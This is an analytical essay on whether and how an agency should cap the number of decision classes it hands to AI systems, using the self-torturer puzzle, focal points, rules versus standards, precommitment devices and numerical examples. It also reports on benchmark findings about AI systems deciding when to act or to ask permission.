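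In an earlier draft of the same paper, Portmore applies the idea to Faizal, who has resolved to stop at 50 and is now there, but would prefer to be at 51. He might get there by knocking the dial accidentally, but he can't choose to do that. To move to 51 by choice, he would have to reconsider his resolution, and his only motive would be the desire for more money that the resolution was meant to overcome. Portmore holds that reconsidering would be a bad response to his reasons unless something relevant had changed, such as how he ranks his aims. On this view, Faizal ought not to choose 51 even though it is better than 50.

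This explains why refusing 301 at 300 can be rational, without assuming any hidden harm in 301. People can still accept single offers, since someone who faces only one choice doesn't need a resolution. It also gives guidance to someone who can't change his preferences. Portmore complains that Arntzenius and McCarthy tell the self-torturer his preferences are irrational but not what to do while he has them.

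However, Portmore also says that if a pill would cause Faizal to move to 51, he should take it. Taking a pill to get the money looks much like giving in to the wish he resolved to resist. Likewise, an agency with a cap of 20 classes would have to refuse a request to automate a twenty-first, but might be free to install a software update that it knew would automate that class by default. A workable cap would have to cover both the request and the update. Portmore defends his principle about resolutions mainly as intuitive, which will not persuade those who see nothing wrong with planning to stop at 25 and then stopping at 26.

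### What either view implies for a cap

Even if a best point exists and the agency can't locate it, it doesn't follow that the agency should set a limit in advance. Budolfson recommends going up one setting at a time until you can tell that you have passed the best one, and then stopping. He compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. Each day you stay in, you win $10,000 if the number is higher than the number of days played, and lose $100 if it isn't. The best strategy is to play until you first lose.

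The advice works well in the game because you discover your mistake at once and it costs you only $100. It would also work for the agency as described. The agency would stop at 30 classes, where it first notices that it was better off nine classes earlier, and would still have a net result of 12 units. But if it could notice a loss only by comparing points 40 classes apart, it would continue to 46 and end up with 3.68 units. In this example, the agency overshoots the best stopping point by roughly half the number of classes it takes to notice a loss. The case for fixing a line in advance is therefore stronger when harm takes longer to show.

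Uncertainty also affects where the line should go. Suppose the agency's advisers think the total loss is equally likely to be n²/25, n²/50 or n²/100 units. If they knew which, they would recommend a cap of 12 or 13, 25, or 50 classes, respectively. Since they don't know, a cap of 21 has the best expected result. That is below the middle figure of 25 because going too far does the most damage if the losses are steep. A cap of 20 would do almost as well, so choosing a round number need not be careless.

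Suppose no best point exists, either because the agency's goals are vague or because nothing settles how much money a given amount of control is worth. Evidence can still show that 3 classes are too few and 60 too many, but the agency has to make an arbitrary choice somewhere in between.

| Question about the cap | If there is a best point | If there is only an acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| May the agency refuse a handover that saves money and does no noticeable harm? | Yes, if the unnoticed harm may exceed the saving | Yes, because it has to stop somewhere |
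| Must it prove that its number is exactly right? | No, because nobody can locate the right number | No, because there isn't one |
| Could better evidence show that 22 is a better cap than 20? | Yes | Not if both are in the range |
| If two agencies with the same work and values choose different caps, is one of them wrong? | At least one has missed the best point, perhaps blamelessly | Not necessarily |
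| Should it accept a genuine one-off offer? | Only if the saving exceeds the harm, noticed or not | Usually, if the harm is too small to notice |

A defender of the cap therefore doesn't need to settle whether a best point exists before answering a manager who says that one more class would make no noticeable difference. But the dispute affects how the agency should review its cap. If there is a best point, the agency should keep paying for studies of what it loses by delegating, as long as the likely improvement is worth their cost, and move the cap as the results come in. If there is only a range, further studies are of little use once they have shown that 20 is well inside it.

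Neither view gives the agency a reason to keep to exactly 20 once it has chosen that number. If the best number is 25, the twenty-first handover would be an improvement, and if there is only a range, 21 is probably in it too. Quinn and Portmore would say that the earlier decision is itself the reason. Anyone who rejects that answer has to look for a reason in the effects of having and keeping a rule.

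## How can a line be arbitrary in its place and still be rational to hold?

An agency that caps delegation at 20 classes of decision may have to explain why it has a cap at all, why the cap is somewhere near 20, and why it is 20 rather than 21. It can have good reasons for having a cap and for setting it near 20, but no reason to prefer 20 to 21. The running example, in which the net result after n classes is n − n²/50 units, shows how different these questions are.

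| Cap | Net result | Share of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 64% |
| 17 | 11.22 | just under 90% |
| 18 | 11.52 | 92% |
| 20 | 12 | 96% |
| 25 | 12.5 | 100% |
| 32 | 11.52 | 92% |
| 33 | 11.22 | just under 90% |
| No cap | −100 | – |

Any cap from 18 to 32 achieves at least 90% of the best possible result. Without a cap, the agency hands over everything and ends at −100. Adopting any cap in that range improves the result by more than 111 units, while switching from one cap in the range to another changes it by less than 1.

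An agency can have a reason to keep a cap of 20 even if nobody can say why it is 20 rather than another number in the range. A manager might argue that the cap should go because the number is unexplained, but the same argument would defeat a cap at any other number in the range. An agency that accepted it each time would have no cap, which is the one result it has a strong reason to avoid.

### Picking and choosing

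Philosophers usually describe this situation with terms from "Picking and Choosing" (*Social Research*, 1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. People *choose* when they take an option because they prefer it to the others. They *pick* when they take one even though no preference singles it out, as a shopper does with identical cans.

As Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, explains, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser defend picking as rational in three kinds of case:

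- The options are equally good, like the cans.
- The options differ, but the person can't tell how. For example, one of two identical doors has treasure behind it.
- The person could compare the options, but it isn't worth the trouble, as when somebody books one of several decent hotels.

They do not discuss AI, but a cap could fit any of these descriptions. If there is only a range of acceptable stopping points, the numbers in it are much like the cans. If there is a best number and the agency can't find it, the numbers are like the doors, except that every door in the range has most of the treasure behind it. If a study could find the best number, the agency might still do better not to pay for it. A cap drawn at random from 18 to 32 falls short of the best by 0.37 units on average, so the study would be worth less than the benefit of a single handover.

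The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says the paper deeply influenced his work on public policy, thinks it sometimes makes sense for government officials to pick. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, is more reserved and considers it moot to call a pick "rational", because nothing in a person's earlier commitments lets us work out which option she will pick. The agency can still defend its decision to pick a number without claiming that it reasoned its way to 20. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, similarly concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification.

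In an article for the University of Reading, Elson takes this attitude to the self-torturer. At £10,000 a turn, he would stop after five turns, accepting an occasional ache in his arm for £50,000, but he thinks stopping at £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. He observes that people often settle on prominent numbers, such as eight hours of sleep or 2°C of global warming. There may be good reasons for a target of roughly that size, but they are rarely precise enough to rule out a slightly different one.

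### When the agency should not just pick

Picking is safe in the example because the range is wide and the agency's result changes slowly within it. Suppose instead that delegation did no harm up to 25 classes, but the twenty-sixth handover removed the last people who could run the office by hand, losing 50 units. Only caps from 23 to 25 would keep at least 90% of the best result, and a cap of 26 would leave the agency 24 units worse off than if it had never delegated. The agency would do well to pay for a study to find the drop. Without one, it should set its cap well below its best guess of where the drop is.

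Stopping too late can also be worse than stopping too early. Caps of 18 and 32 both leave the agency with 11.52 units, but if it stops at 18 it can still hand over more classes later, whereas if it goes on to 32 it may be unable to take the extra ones back. If handovers are hard to reverse, the agency should pick a cap from the lower part of the range.

The agency may not know the range at all. Some advisers think the total loss is equally likely to be n²/25, n²/50 or n²/100 units. The caps that achieve at least 90% of the best result run from 9 to 16 on the steepest estimate, from 18 to 32 on the middle one, and from 35 to 65 on the shallowest, so no cap is in all three ranges. The agency can still choose a cap by its average result, and any cap from 15 to 28 gives at least 90% of the best expected result. But if the losses turn out to be steep, a cap of 28 yields −3.36 units and a cap of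 15 yields 6, so these caps aren't interchangeable the way cans are.

Picking is also not appropriate every time reasons fail to settle a choice. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses "hard cases", in which there are reasons for each option and they don't settle which to take, yet taking one arbitrarily seems wrong. Chang (2017) considers the suggestion that such choices are hard because we lack information. Where that is true, the agency should look for the information before it picks. Whether AI systems should decide to close businesses or to take away professional licences could be a hard case. People who would not mind the agency choosing the number 20 at random would be offended if it settled this question the same way.

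### What a number gains after the agency has picked it

Once the agency has set the cap at 20, the cap's effects can give the agency a new reason to refuse a twenty-first class.

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who need to coordinate without talking often settle on whatever option stands out. Two people who lose each other in an unfamiliar city might both go to the main railway station, even if it is inconvenient, because each expects the other to think of it. Such an option is called a *focal point*, or *Schelling point*.

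Scott Alexander applied the idea to slippery slopes in a 2012 essay, *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. He is playing a computer game and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and they will seem so again at 12:10. So he compares stopping at midnight with playing all night, which he would probably do if he abandoned the only stopping point he finds credible. Midnight makes no special difference to how tired he will be, but it is a round number that he can fix on early in the evening, and 12:10 would be harder to defend.

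If exceeding the cap means going all the way to 100 classes, the agency loses 112 units. The twenty-first class gains only 0.18, so the agency should refuse it if accepting would raise the chance of a complete slide by more than about 1 in 620. Bratman predicted that the slide would follow, but here a small risk of it is enough to justify refusing. The risk would have to be greater for a shorter slide, about 7% for one that ends at 37 classes.

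This argument can also work against the cap. If people see it block an obviously good proposal, they may turn against it and abolish it, so refusing the proposal may also risk a slide. The agency has to judge which risk is greater, which will depend on the size of the benefit and how the staff regard the cap.

In Alexander's other main example, each step changes the person's preferences, a danger the self-torturer doesn't face. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder, and then repeats the offer. Gandhi would be willing to take five pills and stop. But by then his values would have shifted slightly, and he would be comfortable going from 95% of his original reluctance down to 90%. An agency's preferences might shift too. Staff who have never decided a licence application themselves may see less value in having people decide them. A cap set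 by their predecessors would preserve some influence for the older view, though the newer staff are not necessarily wrong.

A focal point also helps people defend one another's interests. Alexander imagines a country with fifty-one small religions, each with 1% of the population, and a hostile 49% who belong to none. No religion minds much when the government bans one of the others, but after three bans the hostile group outnumbers the remaining religions' members. The religions would have done better to defend a single principle that covered them all. Likewise, the fisheries office might not care whether AI systems take over restaurant licensing. If each office objects only when its own work is next, every proposal meets one opponent. A cap gives every office the same rule to defend, and they only have to count to 20 to know whether somebody has breached it.

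So the agency may have a modest reason to prefer 20 to 19 or 23, since people remember round numbers. Champagne discusses a similar suggestion by the political theorist Jon Elster, that people may pick an option because it catches the eye. Champagne objects that adding such an influence turns picking into choosing. A shopper may reach for the nearest can without having any reason to prefer it. But an agency that needs hundreds of people to remember the same limit does have a reason to prefer a memorable number, although that reason has nothing to do with the merits of delegating a twenty-first class.

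The cap also saves time spent on argument. Suppose a proper review of one proposal takes staff time worth a tenth of a unit. Reviewing each of the remaining 80 classes once would use up 8 units, two thirds of what the agency gains by delegating, and managers could submit the same proposals again the next year.

Some exceptions leave a line intact. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, apparently without weakening free speech in general. His other example, the ban on shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, is less reassuring because, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, it comes from a US Supreme Court opinion that upheld an activist's conviction for distributing pamphlets against conscription.

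*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) offers a way to tell safer exceptions from more dangerous ones. In its account, people's theories influence their choice of rules, and their rules influence their decisions. If the agency allows a twenty-first class because nobody would notice the difference, it accepts a theory that supports the twenty-second class equally well. If it allows the class because a flood has closed half its offices, the theory covers only emergencies.

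### Rules and standards

Legal scholars know this trade-off as the choice between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* contrasts a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers who write a rule decide in advance what counts as too fast, whereas a standard leaves drivers to judge it on the road and courts to judge it again afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, which makes it attractive when the same question comes up often.

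Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) stresses what we give up in return. A rule identifies cases by features that only roughly match its purpose, so it will be *over-inclusive*, covering some cases its purpose doesn't, and *under-inclusive*, missing some its purpose does cover. The agency's cap has both faults. It may stop an AI system from sending receipts for fishing permits, which would harm nobody, just because 20 other classes came first. It also lets the agency include closing businesses among the 20.

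A standard such as "appropriate human oversight" could in principle avoid both errors, but people make other errors when they apply one. How many they make depends on what they compare each proposal with. Officials who compare it with the agency's position nine classes earlier would do exactly as well as the cap of 20, while those who compare it only with the present position would approve every proposal.

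*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) provides some evidence about how AI systems deal with rules and standards. The study gave ten AI models 156 short scenarios in which an assistant must decide whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one, a user asks the assistant to clean up generated files. Moving a file to the trash seems to be within the request, but deleting it permanently may not be. When the scenarios left this to judgement, how often each model chose to act varied across equivalent ways of asking the question, by 4.2 to 52.5 percentage points depending on the model. The three computer-science students who labelled the scenarios agreed with one another only moderately.

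Explicit rules gave far steadier results. Pochampally tested three of the models on cases that a written policy settled, and their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were mostly synthetic, so the results show that the models can follow a clear rule but are weak evidence of how they would behave in a busy office. The tests also concern limits that AI systems apply to single actions, whereas officials would have to apply a cap on classes of decision, and they may have reasons to evade it.

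The same study illustrates how a crude rule can do well on average while ignoring most of the features that matter. Pochampally wrote a three-line program that looks mainly for risky words, such as words for deletion, and asks for permission when it finds one. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But across 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether the user could undo the action, the program changed its decision in only 9. He designed it to make this point after seeing the scenarios, so its high score is not a reason to use it.

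### Judging each delegation on its merits

The main alternative to a bright line is to estimate, for each kind of decision, whether an AI system would do better than people. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) set out a mathematical version in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They weigh how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its *reach* (the options open to it).

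One example shows how accuracy and values interact. A box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 units, and Alice can open it and take what is inside or leave it shut. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can look into another box first, which rules out one of the amounts. If he valued money exactly as Alice does, letting him decide would bring her 2.33 on average. But his payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when she would want it shut, or the reverse. Letting him decide then brings her only 1.92 on average, less than the 2 she gets by always opening the box, so she should decide for herself.

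But delegating can be better when the other party has access to more options. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can access three boxes, while he can access those and two better ones. She can expect an average of 0.67 from a box and he can expect 1.9, so she would gain by delegating to him even if he charged her one unit.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that *universal* delegation, or being willing to let the system make any decision, is rational only under very strict conditions. Roughly, Alice would have to agree with the system's preferences between any two actions once she knew what it believed and valued. Delegating decisions of a particular kind requires much less, and can be rational even when the system's values differ considerably from hers.

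This approach has several advantages over a cap. An agency using it can automate permit receipts and refuse to automate business closures, whichever is proposed first. The approach also accounts for improvements in AI systems and can justify accepting a very valuable twenty-first class. It still gives the agency a reason to want some limits, because a system that can be trusted with licence renewals may not be trustworthy with everything.

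However, it does not yet deal with the problem that makes Quinn's case difficult. Herrmann and colleagues assume that the person delegating maximises expected utility, and they leave sequential decisions for later work. An agency that assessed each of its 100 classes separately would still conclude that it should hand them all over. Herrmann and colleagues also sketch a version in which Alice learns by trial whether to delegate, but an agency that did this would record a gain after every trial and learn to keep delegating. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

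*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) comes closer to dealing with a series. It proposes *delegation envelopes*, sets of actions that an institution authorises an AI system to take without asking. The more serious an action is, the more confident the system must be that it is authorised. Armesto and Kolb add that an institution may permit each of several steps but prohibit the combination. For example, it might let an employee draft payments and approve them, but not approve a payment she drafted. They list cumulative risk among the reasons for such limits. The proposal is conceptual, with no experimental results, and doesn't specify how much cumulative risk is too much.

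Their own example also contains an arbitrary line. An AI system may rebook an employee's domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200, and must otherwise refer the decision to someone. A limit of 190 or 210 would presumably have worked as well. An institution that wants a system to act on case-by-case judgement without supervision seems to need fixed numbers like this one.

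The agency can also combine the two methods, using estimates to decide which classes to hand over and a cap to decide how many. Suppose half the classes bring 1.2 units each and half bring 0.8. If the agency fills a cap of 20 at random, it can expect to net 12 units. If it fills the cap with the better classes, it nets 16. With estimates this good, the best cap would be 30, but that would net 18 units, only 2 more than the cap of 20.

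### Unequal treatment and lost benefits

A café owner and a market stallholder might apply to the agency on the same day. The café owner gets her licence renewed within the hour, because café licences were the twentieth class to go to an AI system. The stallholder waits six weeks for an official, because stall licences would have been the twenty-first. The stallholder can fairly complain that the agency treats like cases differently.

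The agency can tell her that any stopping point would have left somebody just beyond it. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the twenty-first class was hers. Even if the position of the cap is arbitrary, the agency can take care over which classes fall on each side of it. If stall licences missed out because their manager filed the proposal a week late, the agency was arbitrary where it didn't need to be. It could have compared the classes and chosen those where speed mattered most to applicants or where mistakes were easiest to correct. If two classes were still tied, it could have drawn lots in public, so that neither group would suspect favouritism.

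The complaint is also weaker if the outcomes on either side of the line are almost equally good. The stallholder still gets a decision, and perhaps a more careful one. If the agency used some of its savings to hire more officials for the remaining classes, she might wait two weeks instead of six. That would reduce the unfairness without moving the line.

The other objection is that the cap gives up real benefits. In the basic example, a cap of 20 gives up only half a unit compared with the best stopping point, or 4% of what the agency could have had. But that figure holds only if the original estimate of the losses was right and stays right. If AI systems improved until the total loss was only n²/100 units, the best cap would be 50, with a net result of 25 units. An agency that stayed at 20 would get 16 and forgo 9, which is far more than it could have lost by picking the wrong number from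 18 to 32.

Some of those lost units may also matter a great deal to particular people. If a hospital could save several patients a week by letting an AI system sort its emergency scans, keeping a memorable number would not be a good enough reason to refuse. The risk that one exception would lead to many more might be a good enough reason, if that risk were large and the hospital had no safer way to make the exception. One safer way might be to allow the AI sorting because the system has saved lives in trials, a reason that would not apply to most proposals to save staff time.

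## Can an institution commit to a line, and when may it move it?

Andreou (2005), in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argues that small steps can harm an institution even if its members all want the same thing. Environmental damage, on this account, can flourish without the conflict of interest often used to explain it, in which each polluter gains and everyone shares the harm. Where each act has a negligible effect, even a "unified collective" can ruin itself by following preferences that are well-informed and understandable but circular.

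The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) describes the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of taking a gas-guzzling car out for fun. The drive gives some pleasure, and its emissions normally do no meaningful harm. On Andreou's argument, a single government that decided about every drive could reason this way each time, so the problem may not be just a lack of coordination among the millions of people who make such choices separately.

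Her survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the practical problem of how to stop from the theoretical problem of what makes stopping rational. One practical remedy, from Robert Nozick, is to let a step symbolise the steps that would follow. A self-torturer who has moved up ten settings might see the eleventh as standing for all the rest, and so refuse it. An agency's staff could feel the same way about a twenty-first class of decision, but their successors might not. The other remedies change what a person gains by continuing, or remove the power to continue. An institution can use both, but it must first deal with a problem that a unified collective doesn't have.

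### A hundred separate approvals

Suppose the agency has 100 offices, each responsible for one class of decision. The head of each office decides whether to hand its work to an AI system, and none of them hears what the others decide. Each head is in much the same position as the amnesiac self-torturer, who treats every offer as the only one. Tenenbaum and Raffman admit that "amnesiac" is a slight misnomer, since he must be ignorant of future offers as well as past ones. An office head could easily be unaware that 40 offices have already automated their work and that the supplier plans to visit 40 more.

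Non-segmentation permits each head to accept the offer she receives. The vague-project theory would permit her to refuse it for the sake of human control only if she knew that she faced a series, and she does not. So all 100 classes go to AI systems and the agency ends at −100 units, although no official has reasoned badly.

Unlike the amnesiac, who cannot recover what he has forgotten, the agency could count its handovers. With a shared register, each head would know about the series and so could refuse another handover. But she would still have little incentive to refuse, because her own office would lose a visible saving and the protection would go mostly to other offices.

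Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why knowing about later offers should matter to someone who will be free to refuse them. An office head can answer this more easily than the self-torturer can, because other people will decide on the later offers. If her approval now makes theirs more likely, she cannot offset that by resolving to stop later.

This is an argument for setting the limit at the level of a director, board or legislature that can see the whole series of decisions. A limit for each office would achieve nothing here, because if every head may hand over one class, all 100 can comply while the agency hands over everything.

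### Office-holders who start afresh

Institutions also forget over time. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, model a succession of office-holders whose actions bring immediate benefits but add to a stock, such as accumulated emissions. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, catastrophe may strike at any time, at a constant rate. The tipping point may lie ahead, or society may have been past it from the start. Let q be the initial probability that society was already past it, and Δ the rate of catastrophe. After t years without a catastrophe, the probability falls to

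q·e^(−Δt) / (1 − q + q·e^(−Δt))

If q is 50% and Δ is 0.1 a year, ten safe years reduce that probability to about 27%. But in the model, each new office-holder ignores the safe years and starts again from a fixed estimate.

Guillouet and Martimort find that a cap on early actions can improve matters when office-holders are too pessimistic, meaning that they overestimate the chance that society is already past the tipping point. The cap can help because people who think the danger is already present see less to gain by holding back. The result holds when the possible later tipping point is either close enough or distant enough. If office-holders are too optimistic, the same formula can give a minimum level of action instead of a cap.

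The model is about the environment, but a director who believes that her agency has already lost control to AI might likewise see little point in restraint. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that institutions that retain what they have learned when leaders change need blunt caps less than institutions with high turnover. If so, an agency whose directors leave every two years has a better case for a fixed numerical cap than one with a stable staff and good records.

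### Ways to make a line hard to move

The best-known story of self-binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song would lure him into danger, so he has his companions tie him to the mast and resist his attempts to get free. Andreou's survey also describes the gentler method of making the unwanted choice less attractive. Someone who keeps failing to save for retirement might join a payroll scheme that charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. If she hates breaking promises, she might promise a friend that she will save.

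Institutions can make a cap harder to raise in several ways.

| Device | What it makes harder | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The agency's director cannot raise the cap alone | The legislature can repeal the law by an ordinary vote |
| Entrenchment in a constitution or charter | An ordinary law cannot override the cap | Courts or officials can reinterpret the wording |
| Supermajority | A narrow majority cannot raise the cap | A larger majority can, and a minority can block good changes |
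| Delay | Nobody can raise the cap in a hurry | The same people can raise it after waiting |
| Treaty | One party cannot rewrite the terms alone | It may be able to withdraw, or to cheat unnoticed |
| Outside auditor | The agency cannot easily exceed the cap in secret | It can exceed the cap openly, or look for a more lenient auditor |

Whether a device is useful depends on why people want to raise the cap. The month's notice helps the saver because she prefers spending to saving only when a treat is close. A director who wants this year's savings to fix this year's budget has a similar problem, and a two-year delay might solve it. But the self-torturer wants the next setting as much a year in advance as on the day. With preferences like his, a delay helps only by giving other people time to object and allowing more evidence to be gathered.

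A supermajority rule is also weaker than it looks if the same proposal can keep coming back. Suppose a board has nine members, and each has a 60% chance of supporting a higher cap. The proposal would pass about 73% of the time under a simple majority, and requiring six votes reduces this to 48%. But if the members vote afresh every year for five years, the chance that the proposal gets six votes at least once is 96%. One such vote is enough to defeat the cap if the handovers that follow are hard to reverse.

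An institution needs to protect its staff as well as the rule. A statute may reserve eighty classes of decision for people, but the agency will struggle to obey it once nobody there knows how to make those decisions. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that only a supermajority should be able to change the budgets of institutions working to prevent long-term harm. Sahoo would also require human deliberation for high-impact decisions, because people lose the ability to deliberate when they stop using it.

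In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity becomes too weak to recover after 15–20 years. Milder safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, only delay this to 25–35 years. These figures come from the equations Sahoo chose rather than from observations of institutions. They are therefore poor evidence about when a real institution would reach that point, but the case for funding the staff does not depend on them.

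### Whom does the line bind?

People who entrench a rule mostly bind others, unlike Odysseus, who bound himself. The political theorist Jon Elster, whose *Ulysses and the Sirens* made the story a standard model of self-binding, had doubts about applying it to societies and later decided that he had still taken the idea too seriously. He warned that it can be very misleading to treat a collective as one large individual. He was influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to restrain themselves, only others. For example, a departing director might entrench a cap because she expects her successor to disagree with it.

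Constitutions raise the same problem on a larger scale. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over our lives today, and defends constitutional limits as a form of self-binding. Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, objects that such limits differ from Odysseus's ropes in two ways. Odysseus knows in advance that the song will cloud his judgement, whereas later citizens who want to change a constitution may be thinking clearly and simply disagree with its founders. Judges who enforce a constitution must also use their own judgement about what it requires, while Odysseus's companions only have to carry out an order.

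Waldron's first objection, applied to the agency, is strongest when later staff sincerely believe, after studying the evidence, that AI systems make better decisions. It is weaker when they mainly want to get through a difficult financial year. His second objection applies more to standards than to bright lines, although even an auditor who only has to count to 20 may have to judge what counts as a separate class.

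In a review of Waldron's work, Estlund reads its central thesis as the claim that reasonable disagreement is too broad and deep to leave any moral basis for restraining majorities through judicial review. Estlund points out that disagreement alone would not support this. The argument depends on objections that deserve a veto, not crazy or vicious ones. A critic can then use the same thesis against majority rule, since people may reasonably disagree about that too.

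In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber says Waldron's arguments substantially influenced him but underestimate how complex the institutions of constitutional self-government are. For example, if a public governs itself through courts and agencies as well as a legislature, a rule that lets one of these bodies restrain another may be part of that public's self-government. The dissertation *Ulysses Rebound* rejects the assumption that a real commitment must be self-imposed, which it finds on both sides of the debate. If that assumption is false, a cap the legislature imposes on the agency can be a real commitment even though the agency never chose it.

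This debate is about constitutions, but defenders of a cap on delegation to AI have the further reply that handing work over irreversibly also binds the people who come later. Staff who inherit a cap of 20 can argue for raising it, but if they inherit 100 automated classes and no trained clerks, they may be unable to go back. Anyone who worries about one generation deciding for the next should therefore worry at least as much about the handovers as about the cap.

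But this reply supports only moderate entrenchment. If raising the cap requires near-unanimity, a few people can keep the founders' cap in place even when almost everyone else who now has to live with it wants to raise it. Letting a modest supermajority change the cap at a scheduled review gives later staff more say and still makes it hard to raise the cap on impulse.

### When rivals go on

An institution that has overcome its own temptations may still face competitors. Suppose two firms have the same gains and losses from delegation as the agency, n − n²/50 units, and know this formula. A firm that delegates more classes than its rival also takes half a unit of business from it for each extra class.

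| Firm A hands over | Firm B hands over | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 37 | 25 | 15.62 | 6.5 |
| 37 | 37 | 9.62 | 9.62 |

Each firm does better with 37 classes than with 25, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both choose 25 than if they both choose 37. If the stakes were a whole unit per class, each would go to 50 and net zero.

A firm that binds only itself to 25 loses 3.12 units if its rival goes to 37 anyway. It needs a limit that binds both, such as a regulation or, for states, a treaty. Here an outside auditor helps by telling each party whether the other is complying. A firm without such an agreement could still announce that it will stay at 25 as long as its rival stays below 30. That limits its losses and gives the rival a reason to hold back.

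Writing this condition in advance matters. If the firm adopts an unconditional cap and abandons it when a competitor moves ahead, it is responding to something it could easily have predicted. The pressure may still be real, and keeping the cap might ruin the firm. But the firm should then admit that it cannot sustain its commitment, not claim that new evidence has shown the limit to be too low.

Public agencies usually face less of this pressure. A licensing office does not lose applicants because the office in the next region has automated more of its work. Its minister may still ask why the other office is cheaper, and it will need an answer, but it can survive without matching the other office.

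### Telling a new reason from an old one

An agency must sometimes be free to move a cap, because the cap's exact place is arbitrary and circumstances change. But it already took some arguments for moving the cap into account when it set it, such as "this would save money" and "nobody would notice one more class". On Quinn's principle, these arguments give the agency no reason to reconsider, so it needs a way to recognise them.

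"Nothing has gone wrong so far" is harder to classify. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, ten safe years reduce the probability of danger from 50% to 27% if the danger, when present, causes a catastrophe at a rate of 0.1 a year. At a rate of 0.01, the same ten years reduce it only to 47.5%. Safe years are evidence to the extent that a danger would have caused trouble by now. An agency that has never tried to run an office without its AI system learns little from them about whether it could.

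Fixed review dates help in two ways. They limit how often people can repeat an argument, which matters because the board in the earlier example has a 48% chance of raising the cap in one vote but a 96% chance of raising it at least once in five. They also let the agency consider several handovers together. Williamson, commenting on Andreou's work on self-control, describes a hypothetical writer who plays the game *Zelda* every day for a month instead of writing a paper. Comparing the whole month of play with a few days of play and a finished paper, the writer prefers the second without hesitation.

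The batches have to be large enough for the agency to notice the loss. It notices none across eight classes, so if it considered eight more at each review, it would approve every batch. With batches of nine, it would go from 20 to 29 and then stop, because the next nine would bring 9 units of benefit and a noticeable loss of 12.06.

The agency should also compare each proposal with its starting point and the positions in between, as White would require, so that its baseline does not rise with every handover.

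The burden of proof should normally fall on whoever wants to raise the cap, because wrongly raising it takes longer to correct than wrongly refusing to. Suppose a proposal would bring 2 units of benefit a year if its supporters are right and lose 2 units a year if they are wrong. If the agency wrongly refuses, it can correct the mistake at the next review in five years, having forgone 10 units. If it wrongly accepts and needs twenty-five years to rebuild its staff, it loses 50. So it should accept only if it is more than five-sixths sure that the supporters are right.

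The burden of proof may shift to those who want to keep the line when waiting does permanent harm, as it would if patients died because a hospital refused to use an AI system. An exception that expires on a fixed date could let the hospital use the system at once, provided its doctors keep practising the work in the meantime.

Frequent changes of course do harm of their own. Andreou's survey discusses John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. In this version, neither obeying nor refusing is better and the two are not equally good, so either choice is defensible. But if Abraham sets out and turns back at the foot of the mountain, he has damaged his son's trust for nothing, and would have done better never to set out. Similarly, an agency that pays to keep trained clerks for ten years and then abandons its cap has spent the money and loses most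 of what the cap was meant to protect.

### A proposal to double the cap

Suppose the agency holds its first review five years after setting its cap at 20. A manager proposes raising the cap to 40. She argues that this would save money, that no single handover would make a noticeable difference, that a neighbouring agency has already reached 35, and that a new AI system makes half as many mistakes as the old one.

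The agency expected the first two arguments when it set the cap. The neighbour's progress is new information, but the agency does not compete with its neighbour, and the number 35 doesn't show whether the neighbour is better off. But nobody could have known five years ago how accurate the new system would be, so the agency should consider what the system changes.

Its advisers originally attributed half of the estimated loss, n²/50 units, to mistakes by AI systems and half to staff forgetting how the agency's work fits together. If the new system halves the first part and the second is unchanged, the total loss is 25% lower. But staff may have forgotten more than the advisers expected. If the second part has grown by a fifth, the total is only 15% lower.

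| Cap | Net result, original losses | Net result, losses 25% lower | Net result, losses 15% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 14 | 13.2 |
| 30 | 12 | 16.5 | 14.7 |
| 33 | 11.22 | 16.67 | 14.49 |
| 40 | 8 | 16 | 12.8 |

If losses have fallen by 25%, as the manager assumes, a cap of 40 is 2 units better than the present cap and far better than no delegation. But it is worse than a cap of 33, so comparing it with intermediate caps already gives a reason against it.

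She also has to show that total losses have fallen by more than a sixth, since otherwise 40 is no better than 20. Her evidence about mistakes covers only half of the loss. To cover the rest, the agency could test its clerks on a sample of old cases without the AI system. If they are much slower or less accurate than they were five years ago, the case for 40 probably fails.

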